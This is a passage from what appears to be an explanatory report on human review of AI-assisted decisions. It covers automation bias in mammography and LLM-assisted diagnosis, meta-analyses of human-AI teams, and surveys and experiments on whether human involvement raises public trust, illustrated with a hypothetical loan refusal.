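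The experiment probably makes reviewers look less useful than they can be. The researchers deliberately gave people and models the same information, so no participant could notice, as Dana's reviewer might, that a missed payment belonged to somebody else. They also didn't test the models on a separate set of applicants, so always following the system may have worked better here than it would with new applicants.

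### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers can often find out the right answer later, for example by following up patients to see who had cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The researchers showed them suggestions from a simulated AI, which the radiologists believed was a new product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

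*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group got most of those mammograms wrong. The figures only compare right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have done without any.

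AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The test included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without the tool and 39% with it.

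Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when readers had the tool (0.44 fixations a second, down from 0.47). Detection fell much more sharply, so less looking probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. In signal detection theory, this would be a higher threshold for reporting a cancer rather than a reduced ability to see one.

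Readers did better with the tool even on the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% with it and 21% without it. This may be because the tool gives every mark a score, and a low score can reassure the reader. For one healthy woman, the tool's three marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read her scan unaided, but only two did with the tool. Chen's team advises manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false alarm. This makes sense, since readers have no mark to check when the tool misses a cancer. But everybody read the cases without AI first, so part of the improvement could have come from seeing them a second time.

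Inexperienced readers can find false alarms harder to dismiss. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the study can't establish that experts are immune to this effect, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment clearly weren't.

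Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) ran a larger crossover study, in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from 200 MRI cases with and without AI. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI, and treats this as a failure of the kind of oversight that Article 14 requires. But the figure is a share of the errors that remained with AI, so it doesn't show whether AI did more harm than good. If clinicians made 20 errors alone and 11 with AI, and bad advice caused five of the 11, automation bias would account for 45.5% of the errors made with AI even though clinicians made nine fewer errors overall.

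*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below what it was without AI advice. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system therefore needs to know how often its advice is wrong and how doctors respond to wrong advice.

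### Physicians and language models

In an early experiment, a language model did little to improve doctors' diagnoses. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 who took part. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

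A later trial in Pakistan had a very different result. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers trained 60 physicians to use language models and then gave only some of them access to one. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a talk about this research, puts what appears to be this trial's gain at 27.5 percentage points and credits the training. The training may explain the gain, but all 60 physicians had it, so the trial can't show how much less untrained physicians would have gained from access to a model.

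Doctors who benefit that much from good advice may also be vulnerable to bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the real recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

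Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice included the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the three planted errors caused all of it, scores on those three cases were about 28 points lower. The KAUST notice describes the comparison group as "unassisted", but both groups had AI advice. Because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, it can't show whether the misled physicians would have done better with no AI.

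### When a pair beats the better of the two

Results vary so much between experiments that it helps to pool them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

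Vaccaro and colleagues report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI performed better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured performance would therefore have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

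When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people from the same pool worked with equally accurate AI systems on different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
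| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, either the person or the AI would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the hotel reviews. The human-AI pairs came close to that on the birds, but on the hotel reviews they were less accurate than the AI alone, despite having plenty of room to improve on it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers who are less accurate than the AI usually can't tell which of its decisions to override well enough to improve the results.

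The kind of task also made a difference. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether to approve a loan. They gained 0.19 when creating something such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later version that covers generative AI and updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

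The loss looks larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. There is no sign that better models have eliminated it. The comparison with the better of the human or the AI working alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers didn't measure the AI alone. Readers of only the other studies will see that AI helps people but may never learn that the AI would have done better without them. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

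Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. At Dana's lender, the model might estimate the risk while the reviewer checks that the records it used belong to the applicant, without second-guessing the estimate. The link is a correlation across very different experiments, so dividing the work this way is promising but has not been shown to improve results.

### Explanations, confidence scores and feedback

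In an article from RSNA, the radiology society, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers have tested versions of the first two suggestions many times, with mostly disappointing results.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. Some vignettes came with a recommendation from a machine-learning model, and the researchers tried several forms of explanation. Having a recommendation produced no statistically significant increase in how often the clinicians agreed with a panel of experts.

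In December 2023, a University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour published an experiment on whether explanations help hospital clinicians spot bad AI outputs. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, describes it as a randomised survey in which doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across more than a dozen US states diagnosed patients with help from AI, including some systematically biased models. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points. With explanations, the loss was still about nine points.

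In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected whether human-AI pairs outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations could produce such gains by persuading people to accept more of a good system's advice, so the result doesn't show that reviewers caught more errors.

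Confidence scores also can't flag a confident mistake like Dana's refusal.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have been too pessimistic about how well people work with AI, because their experiments gave people little chance to learn. The paper re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers told people which answers were right.

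When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When they also had feedback, the pair did better by 0.30. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results whether to believe them. This seems plausible, since a reviewer who never learns how a case ended can't tell a correct explanation from one that is only convincing. But the positive result comes from just 24 comparisons, and the true effect could be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference.

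Feedback of this kind would also be hard to provide in lending. A loan can take years to go bad, and a reviewer who upholds a refusal never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender could instead train reviewers on old loans with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. In a related 2025 experiment cited by Berger and colleagues, Rieger and colleagues found that explaining an AI's weaknesses to people improved how well the people and the AI performed together on a control task.

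General training doesn't seem to be enough for reviewers to catch errors reliably. The physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models and still accepted many of the planted errors. The radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment got roughly the opposite of error training, because the first ten AI suggestions they saw were all correct.

### Deciding first, extra time and second opinions

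Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three designs for this in 2021 with 199 participants. In one, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the AI's answer, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs, taken as a group, than when they saw the advice with an explanation. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so an employer who asks reviewers which design they prefer may well choose a less effective one.

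Giving reviewers more time may not help much on its own. The physicians in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than most reviewers get, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Extra time is useful only if reviewers have a reason to doubt the output and a way to check it. More marks on a screen also lengthen the review without necessarily improving the result. In the 2026 mammography study, cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

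A second opinion from other AI models was one remedy that did work in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. Each rating was the average from three other language models, all from different families.

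The physicians with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the effect could be modest or large. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light may be the more likely cause, because it flagged particular cases for a second look.

The remedy may work less well on an AI's own mistakes. The researchers had inserted the errors in this experiment, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. When a model makes a mistake by itself, models trained on similar data may make the same one. The light would then be green, and the physicians would have even less reason to check.

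*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) proposes another remedy, a second model that withholds predictions likely to be wrong. One reason is that some medical systems are less accurate for certain groups of patients. The clinician then decides those cases unaided. Dana's lender similarly sends doubtful applications to staff, but under this proposal they would not see the estimate. Both remedies make the reviewer depend on a second piece of software, which somebody also has to check.

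### Laboratory cases and ordinary caseloads

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most systems an organisation would agree to use. In the 2023 mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. The tool in the 2026 mammography study was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and half of the cases in the two ChatGPT trials contained planted errors. Researchers use these high error rates because they would need thousands of cases to study an error that occurs once in 500.

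Disease is also more common in experiments than in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has breast cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of scans with and without cancer. One aim was to see how such a high rate of cancer affects radiologists.

High tool error rates make the total harm from automation bias look larger. In the 2026 mammography study, the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If readers' detection rate for the cancers a tool misses falls by 32 percentage points, then with a tool that misses that many, they would miss about 11 more cancers in every 100. If the tool missed only five in 100, they would miss fewer than two more, and the extra cancers it helped them find could easily make up for that.

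But people who rarely see errors may also be worse at spotting them, as Bainbridge warned, and sessions of six or 30 cases are too short to test that. A reviewer who has approved 2,000 correct outputs in a row might catch fewer errors than any of these participants did.

The effect of low stakes is harder to predict. The professionals in the JRC experiment earned about €5 each, and no applicant lost a job or a home because of their decisions. The doctors were diagnosing patients on paper. People may take more care when a mistake could hurt somebody, but interruptions, targets and pressure from managers to clear the queue could make them less careful at work.

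In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people hired through crowdwork sites benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate what trained staff can do. The doctors and bankers in the other experiments had relevant experience, but they used an unfamiliar system for about an hour. A loan officer who has used the same model for three years may have learned where it goes wrong, or may have stopped checking for errors.

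## Experiments and surveys on whether human involvement raises trust

Loan applicants can rarely tell how good a human reviewer is. Someone who is refused sees a letter and perhaps a line on the lender's website about people checking decisions. If human involvement makes applicants trust the lender more, it must be because of what the lender tells them and what they assume. Researchers have asked people what they want, run experiments that change the human's role, and counted who uses AI. These methods can give quite different impressions of the same public.

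### What people say they want

The British figure quoted earlier, that 91% of adults are concerned about computers making important decisions without human input, comes from 200 telephone interviews with "digitally disengaged" people, most of whom avoid email, online banking or smartphones, or need help with them. It therefore doesn't describe British adults in general. The ICO took the figure from *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The survey's main sample was a separate group of 4,947 adults who answered online.

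The telephone group was also worried about nearly everything on the list. Of that group, 93% were concerned about companies selling data for profit, 92% about insecure data and 89% about having too little choice over sharing. These answers show clear unease about data, but the figure is weak evidence of concern about human review in particular. The online sample had to pick the greatest risks, and most often chose insecure data (57%) and sale for profit (54%).

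The ICO also commissioned focus groups, which are better for learning why people hold a view than how many hold it. For *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), the research agency Revealing Reality spoke to 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. Many had received a string of rejections, and the agency chose one of the four groups largely for its negative views of automation.

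The researchers described four levels of automation. Most participants accepted software that filtered out applications that were late or missing documents. They were also fairly positive about software that narrowed the field while a person made the final choice, although they worried that it would reject good candidates who used the wrong keywords. Reactions were mostly negative when software also assessed and recommended candidates, even with human oversight, and everyone disliked full automation.

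Keeping a human in the process didn't resolve these jobseekers' concerns. Some objected to the tests themselves, such as a game in which applicants pump up virtual balloons. One graduate said the game was the problem and didn't mind a computer marking it. Having a recruiter carefully check the scores would do little to address that complaint.

Most participants assumed that humans make better decisions, but they struggled to say why, beyond citing common sense and an ability to read between the lines. Others thought a machine might be fairer. One imagined an interviewer whose face drops on seeing a candidate's age or sex, and said of software, "At least it's consistent". Another thought it would be "a waste of time" for a person to recheck the AI's results. In the *Introduction* to its work on automated recruitment, the ICO acknowledges important evidence that people see automation as potentially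 fairer.

People's answers also depend on what they are comparing AI with. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less concerned about discrimination by AI, while thinking about AI first made people more critical of human decision-makers. A pollster could therefore get more or less support for human review by changing the order of the questions.

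The largest recent study is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a project of the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 54% were wary of trusting AI, although 72% accepted its use. While 70% thought regulation was necessary, only 43% thought current laws were adequate.

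People who want AI regulated don't necessarily want a human reviewer, though officials often cite results like these in support of human oversight. Someone could want strict testing before launch and large fines without caring whether a clerk looks at each file. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety, security and effect on society. If so, a reviewer whose job is to correct mistakes addresses a concern that people feel less strongly.

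Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed people in the UK and Japan for *Support for AI in Public Administration*. In both countries, people were fairly open to AI handling routine administration, but less open to it making decisions that were complex or needed discretion. Support was higher among those who saw AI as beneficial and felt confident with digital tools, and lower among those who feared AI.

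Trust in government also consistently predicted support, while trust in other people in general mattered less. A human reviewer may therefore not reassure a claimant who thinks the welfare agency is out to save money, since the reviewer works for the agency. But the survey shows only that the two attitudes go together, not what would happen if an agency added human review and told people about it.

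### Experiments that add a human

Naomi Aoki, a public management researcher at the University of Tokyo, tested that more directly in an online experiment published in 2021. She studied the effect of assuring people in Japan that "humans are still in the decision loop" when AI helps to prepare plans for nursing care. According to Pickering and colleagues, the assurance led to a statistically significant increase in trust, meaning that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance but not necessarily large.

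Aoki's participants were assured that a human would be involved, but they didn't see a care manager correct a bad plan or any record of how often that happened. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a statement about human involvement can raise trust, whether or not the statement is true.

According to Pickering and colleagues, British research by Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) found that people strongly preferred arrangements in which AI analyses information or makes a recommendation and an official decides. Yet they trusted AI almost as much as human experts on efficiency and performance. They seem to have wanted the official for reasons other than better results, perhaps because they expected to be heard or to get an explanation.

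Choice experiments can show how much human involvement matters to people compared with other features of an AI system. Researchers describe hypothetical systems that vary at random in features such as cost and accuracy, and ask people to choose between them. From thousands of these choices, they can estimate how much each feature adds to a system's appeal.

Horvath and colleagues studied this in 2023 for British parking permits and immigration visas. More human involvement tended to make people more willing to accept a system, but had less effect on whether they thought it was fair. Greater accuracy, a way to appeal and more transparency improved both. There was little sign that human involvement made up for a system's other faults. Green feared that adding a reviewer would make a bad system look acceptable, but these results suggest that people still mind low accuracy when someone tells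 them about it, though organisations rarely tell them.

DSIT ran a choice experiment on sharing personal data between organisations. The identity of the organisations accounted for over 70% of people's preferences, while safeguards accounted for 15%. People found a proposal much more attractive if it involved the NHS and less attractive if it involved big technology companies. The experiment was not about human review, but it fits the finding that people's feelings about an institution matter a great deal.

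The percentages depend on the options in the experiment. The NHS and a technology company are very different organisations. If DSIT had compared two similar hospitals, one with excellent safeguards and one with none, safeguards would have seemed far more important. Participants also had to choose one of the two proposals, even if they objected to both.

Human involvement can also fail to restore trust. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people the same medical advice, attributed to a physician, to AI or to a physician working with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when AI was involved, even alongside a physician. In-Mind cites this study among the evidence that people feel more comfortable when a human is involved, but it supports that claim poorly, because adding a physician did not remove the effect of the AI label.

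These results may differ because trust depends on whether people see a human being added to software or software being added to a human's work. A welfare agency that replaces caseworkers with a model and a reviewer might lose trust, even if people prefer that arrangement to the model alone. A lender that has used automatic scoring for 20 years may get a better reception when it adds the same kind of reviewer.

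### Separating the human from explanation, appeal and outcome

In-Mind lists some of the things people may expect when they hear that a human is involved. They think a human will be better at considering their circumstances and easier to persuade. They may also assume that they can ask for an explanation, or that somebody will be accountable. A human's presence can also make the process feel familiar, as a picture of a bank card does when someone pays by phone.

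An experiment that adds a human may therefore be measuring the effect of the explanation or appeal that participants expect a human to provide. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these effects in a study of 267 people, using loan applications. They varied whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether applicants could contest it. They then measured whether participants thought they had received adequate information ("informational fairness") and whether they thought the procedure was fair ("procedural fairness").

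Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations improved perceived informational fairness and that a chance to contest the decision improved perceived procedural fairness. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either. If Dana's lender wants applicants to see its decisions as fair, this would suggest spending money on better refusal letters and a decent appeals process before advertising a human reviewer.

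The study could easily have missed a small effect of oversight, because its 267 participants were divided among different versions of the scenario. A right to contest also usually requires a person to hear the challenge, so in practice a lender can't offer one without involving people. The result does suggest that applicants care more about being able to reach that person than about knowing that a person is somewhere in the process.

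Who the person is may also matter. In a second project, published in 2025, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people and then ran an experiment with 223 participants on software that enforces rules. They varied the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the model's data. Only the profile affected how people rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' model. Perceived ability and integrity in turn affected whether people thought the decision was fair.

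People do seem to distinguish between reviewers, so employing better ones might help to earn trust. But participants were reacting to a description. A review by "a senior credit specialist" would probably sound better than one by "a clerk", even if the specialist had only ten seconds for each file.

Explanations can also build trust without any change in who decides. Pickering and colleagues describe a British trial by the Behavioural Insights Team and the innovation charity Nesta, which found that people trusted a government chatbot more, and were more willing to use it, after receiving clear information about its purpose and limits. The type of explanation may matter too. Aoki and Maeda conclude in *Explainable AI for Government* that it affects public attitudes when a government algorithm decides against someone.

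In an experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), people rated an algorithm as fairer when it had decided in their favour. This effect was larger than that of telling them that the algorithm was biased against particular groups. If a reviewer reverses the lender's refusal, Dana may well think highly of the lender's process mostly because she got her van.

This makes customer satisfaction a poor measure of oversight. A lender that asks successful applicants whether they trust its decisions will get favorable answers with or without a reviewer. To learn what human review adds, the lender would have to compare applicants who got the same result with and without it, especially those it refused. Most experiments avoid this problem by controlling the outcome, but their participants are not refused real loans.

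The trust people report can also differ from how they act. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) had people work on ethical decisions with a human or AI expert that either advised them or decided for them. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy but less capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. A survey that asked only about moral trust would have led researchers to expect the opposite.

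### Letting people adjust an algorithm

The best-known evidence that human control increases the use of algorithms comes from people who used them, rather than people affected by them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to predict how well students had done in a standardised maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could rely on a statistical model or on their own judgement, and the researchers told them that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

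When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. Another group could change only half of the predictions, but by any amount, and 73% chose it. Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately, mainly because they were less likely to ignore the model and rely on themselves.

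People apparently wanted some say in the prediction, but the amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment, 47% used the model when they couldn't change its predictions, and about 70% used it when they could adjust them, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles.

In this case, human intervention increased adoption and improved results, as governments hope it will. The freedom to intervene persuaded participants to accept a model that was usually better than they were, and a tight limit on intervention kept them from making its results much worse. This differs from the account in official documents, because participants did little to catch the model's errors.

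The same limit would be a problem for a reviewer, because control small enough to be harmless is usually too small to protect the person affected. Suppose Dana's lender let its staff adjust any estimate by one percentage point. They might well complain less about the model, but they could lower Dana's 17% only to 16%, and she would still be refused. Their review would also fail the legal tests of meaningful involvement, which require the power to change the outcome.

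People also don't always need this sort of encouragement. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economics experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that they challenge simple accounts of algorithm aversion. The clinicians who followed wrong advice in the experiments on error-catching didn't need persuading to use AI more. Whether a little control helps depends on whether people were using the system too little to begin with.

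### Whether people need to trust AI to use it

Many people use AI despite worrying about its accuracy, which suggests that distrust is not holding people back. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 people in the UK between November 2025 and March 2026, and found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months and 74% thought inaccurate information was a risk of AI. Even if every non-user was worried about accuracy, at least 33% of adults must have been both users and worried.

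In the international study by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of people used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it, so at least 20% used it regularly despite being wary. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes because of AI. Saying they are wary of AI evidently doesn't make people careful when they use it at work.

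People who are wary of AI may still use it, because trust is only one reason to use something. PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI* reports on an American survey experiment by Kreps and colleagues, who found that people can support AI technologies they don't fully trust. Some thought the benefits outweighed the risks, some expected future versions to be more trustworthy, and others feared missing out.

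Trust may still influence how much people use AI. People in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced economies (57% against 39%) and are more likely to use it regularly (80% against 58%), according to Gillespie and colleagues. Within countries, younger and better-educated people also tend to report more trust and more use. Both patterns are consistent with trust encouraging use.

But using AI could also increase trust, because people who find a tool helpful may stop worrying about it. Training could increase both trust and use, and 50% of people in emerging economies had some AI training, compared with 32% in advanced ones. To show that trust causes use, researchers would need to raise trust in a random half of a group, change nothing else, and see whether that half used AI more than the other half.

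However, Bailiwick Express' *An untameable beast* reports that people came to trust AI less and worry about it more as adoption increased after the release of ChatGPT. Falling trust didn't stop adoption from growing, but it may have slowed it. Or enthusiasts may have adopted AI first, with doubters following later because of their employers or out of curiosity.

People who don't use AI have other reasons as well. When DSIT asked non-users of generative AI in its online sample for their reasons, 44% said they preferred to do things without it, 33% mentioned worries about privacy or security, 32% said they didn't know enough about AI, and 31% mentioned worries about accuracy. A human reviewer might help with accuracy, but probably wouldn't sway people who prefer to do things without AI.

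The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* presents trust as a way to accelerate adoption, but it also found that more than half of UK adults had used generative AI in the past 12 months. Trust doesn't seem to have been a requirement for the technology to spread, though there may still be good reasons to build trust, especially for sensitive uses such as medicine.

All these figures are about people choosing to use a tool, usually a chatbot whose answer they can ignore. Dana, by contrast, didn't choose the scoring model, can't see it and can't ignore its answer. She can only choose whether to apply, and if every lender uses a similar model, she can't apply anywhere without being scored by one. The lender decides whether to adopt the model mainly on the basis of what it expects to gain, so public trust affects that decision only if distrustful customers can go elsewhere or persuade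 politicians to act.

For a public body, the risk that distrust will lead a court or a minister to shut down a service is greater than the risk that people won't use it. Pickering and colleagues point to the UK's 2020 algorithm for awarding exam grades, which the government withdrew soon after a public outcry. In the Netherlands, legal challenges and concern about fairness led to the suspension of automated systems for detecting welfare fraud.

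### Whether unclear rules put firms off

The ICO's case that clearer rules would encourage firms to adopt AI relies on two surveys of businesses. One, in which larger firms named compliance as a barrier, comes from ANS, an IT company that sells AI services. The other linked business leaders' reluctance to unclear regulation, and the ICO cites an article on the technology news site TechRadar for it.

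Commercial surveys may be accurate, but firms that call compliance a barrier can mean different things. A firm may be unsure what the law requires, or it may understand the law and find compliance expensive. It may also have no real use for AI and pick regulation from a list because that sounds better than lack of interest. New guidance would help only the firms that are unsure what the law requires.

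Regulation is less prominent in official figures. When the Office for National Statistics asked UK firms about AI in 2023, the most common barrier was difficulty in finding a use for it (39%), followed by cost (21%) and a lack of expertise (16%). A better definition of meaningful human involvement won't help firms that can't find a use for AI.

Interviews with people inside companies suggest that firms can adopt AI quickly even when their staff are confused about the rules. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Five described confusion about how the AI Act would affect them, and 11 complained of a lack of standards for trustworthy AI. Yet 13 said that companies were rushing to implement AI without properly considering the risks.

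All 15 participants worked for organisations that had already built AI into their main business, so the study couldn't have found a firm that unclear rules had deterred from using AI. Uncertainty didn't stop these organisations, but it may have affected how they adopted AI, since a company that doesn't know what the law requires can go ahead with very little oversight.

An experiment with managers gives further reason to doubt that businesses will buy more AI if a government tells them more about their duties. In 2019, Yong Suk Lee and colleagues showed more than 1,000 American managers randomly chosen information about possible AI regulations and asked about their plans. Managers who read about regulation became less inclined to adopt AI, though they gave more weight to safety and transparency. The experiment measured intentions rather than actions, and it concerned new rules rather than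 clearer ones.

Lower adoption needn't count against the rules. If a lender drops a scoring model whose refusals it can't explain, the public may be better off. Officials tend to argue as if trust, good practice and adoption rise together, but when they don't, a regulator has to decide which one to put first.

### A reviewer who reassures without checking

Human involvement can raise trust in at least some circumstances, but people can seldom find out what the human does. In-Mind warns that this is a bad combination, using the hypothetical example of a hospital where doctors approve diagnoses made by a system called DocBot. Patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval made it no more accurate. They may also expect the doctor to explain it, although the doctor understands DocBot's reasoning no better than anyone else does.

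An organisation can mislead people about human involvement without being dishonest. The ICO's *Key findings* from its review of recruitment says that some employers may wrongly regard a tool as decision support when it is in effect making the decisions. Such an employer would sincerely tell applicants that a human decides. Applicants would believe it, and so would a recruiter who routinely accepted the software's shortlist.

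Suppose 1,000 people a month apply to a lender, and its software wrongly refuses 50 of them. Ten of the 50 ask for a review and get the decision corrected, leaving 40 wrong refusals. The lender then has a clerk click "confirm" on every decision and announces that a person checks each application. This reassures people, and applications rise to 1,200 a month. The software's error rate hasn't changed, so it now wrongly refuses 60 people.

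Suppose also that fewer people challenge a refusal because they think somebody has already looked at it carefully. If only six of the 60 ask for a review, 54 wrong refusals remain, 14 more than before. The lender has more customers and fewer complaints, and could present both as signs that its oversight is working. The drop in challenges is an assumption, though a plausible one. Researchers could test it by giving people the same refusal with and without a reviewer's name on it.

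The added trust can also do some good. Most of the 200 extra applicants get the right decision, and some get a loan they would otherwise have gone without. If people distrust a very good system, even a useless reviewer might bring their trust closer to the level the system's accuracy justifies. Similarly, a doctor whose presence persuades a frightened patient to accept an accurate diagnosis has done some good, whether or not the doctor checked it.

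But this reassurance works equally well for a bad system. It would also be fragile, because patients who discovered that the doctor never looked would have reason to doubt the hospital's other assurances too. An organisation that gets the benefit of a reviewer's presence without paying for the reviewer's time has little reason to start paying for it.

An experimenter could test whether trust depends on the quality of the review by telling some participants that a reviewer catches 13% of errors, others that the reviewer catches 50%, and a third group only that "a human checks every decision". If the third group trusted the system as much as the second, the phrase would be producing more trust than most reviewers have shown they deserve. A lender could also tell Dana what share of errors its reviewers catch, if it had measured this.

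## Records of human review in public services, courts and hiring

Few organisations have measured what share of errors their reviewers catch. Overrides are easier to count, because software can record each time someone changes its output. Counsellors in Polish job centres changed fewer than one output in a hundred in an early count, while American judges in one study rejected more than half of an algorithm's recommendations to detain someone. Neither figure measures how well the reviewers did their job. Judging that requires knowing what they could see, how hard it was to disagree, and what happened to people afterwards, which is often the hardest to find out.

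### Job seekers in Poland

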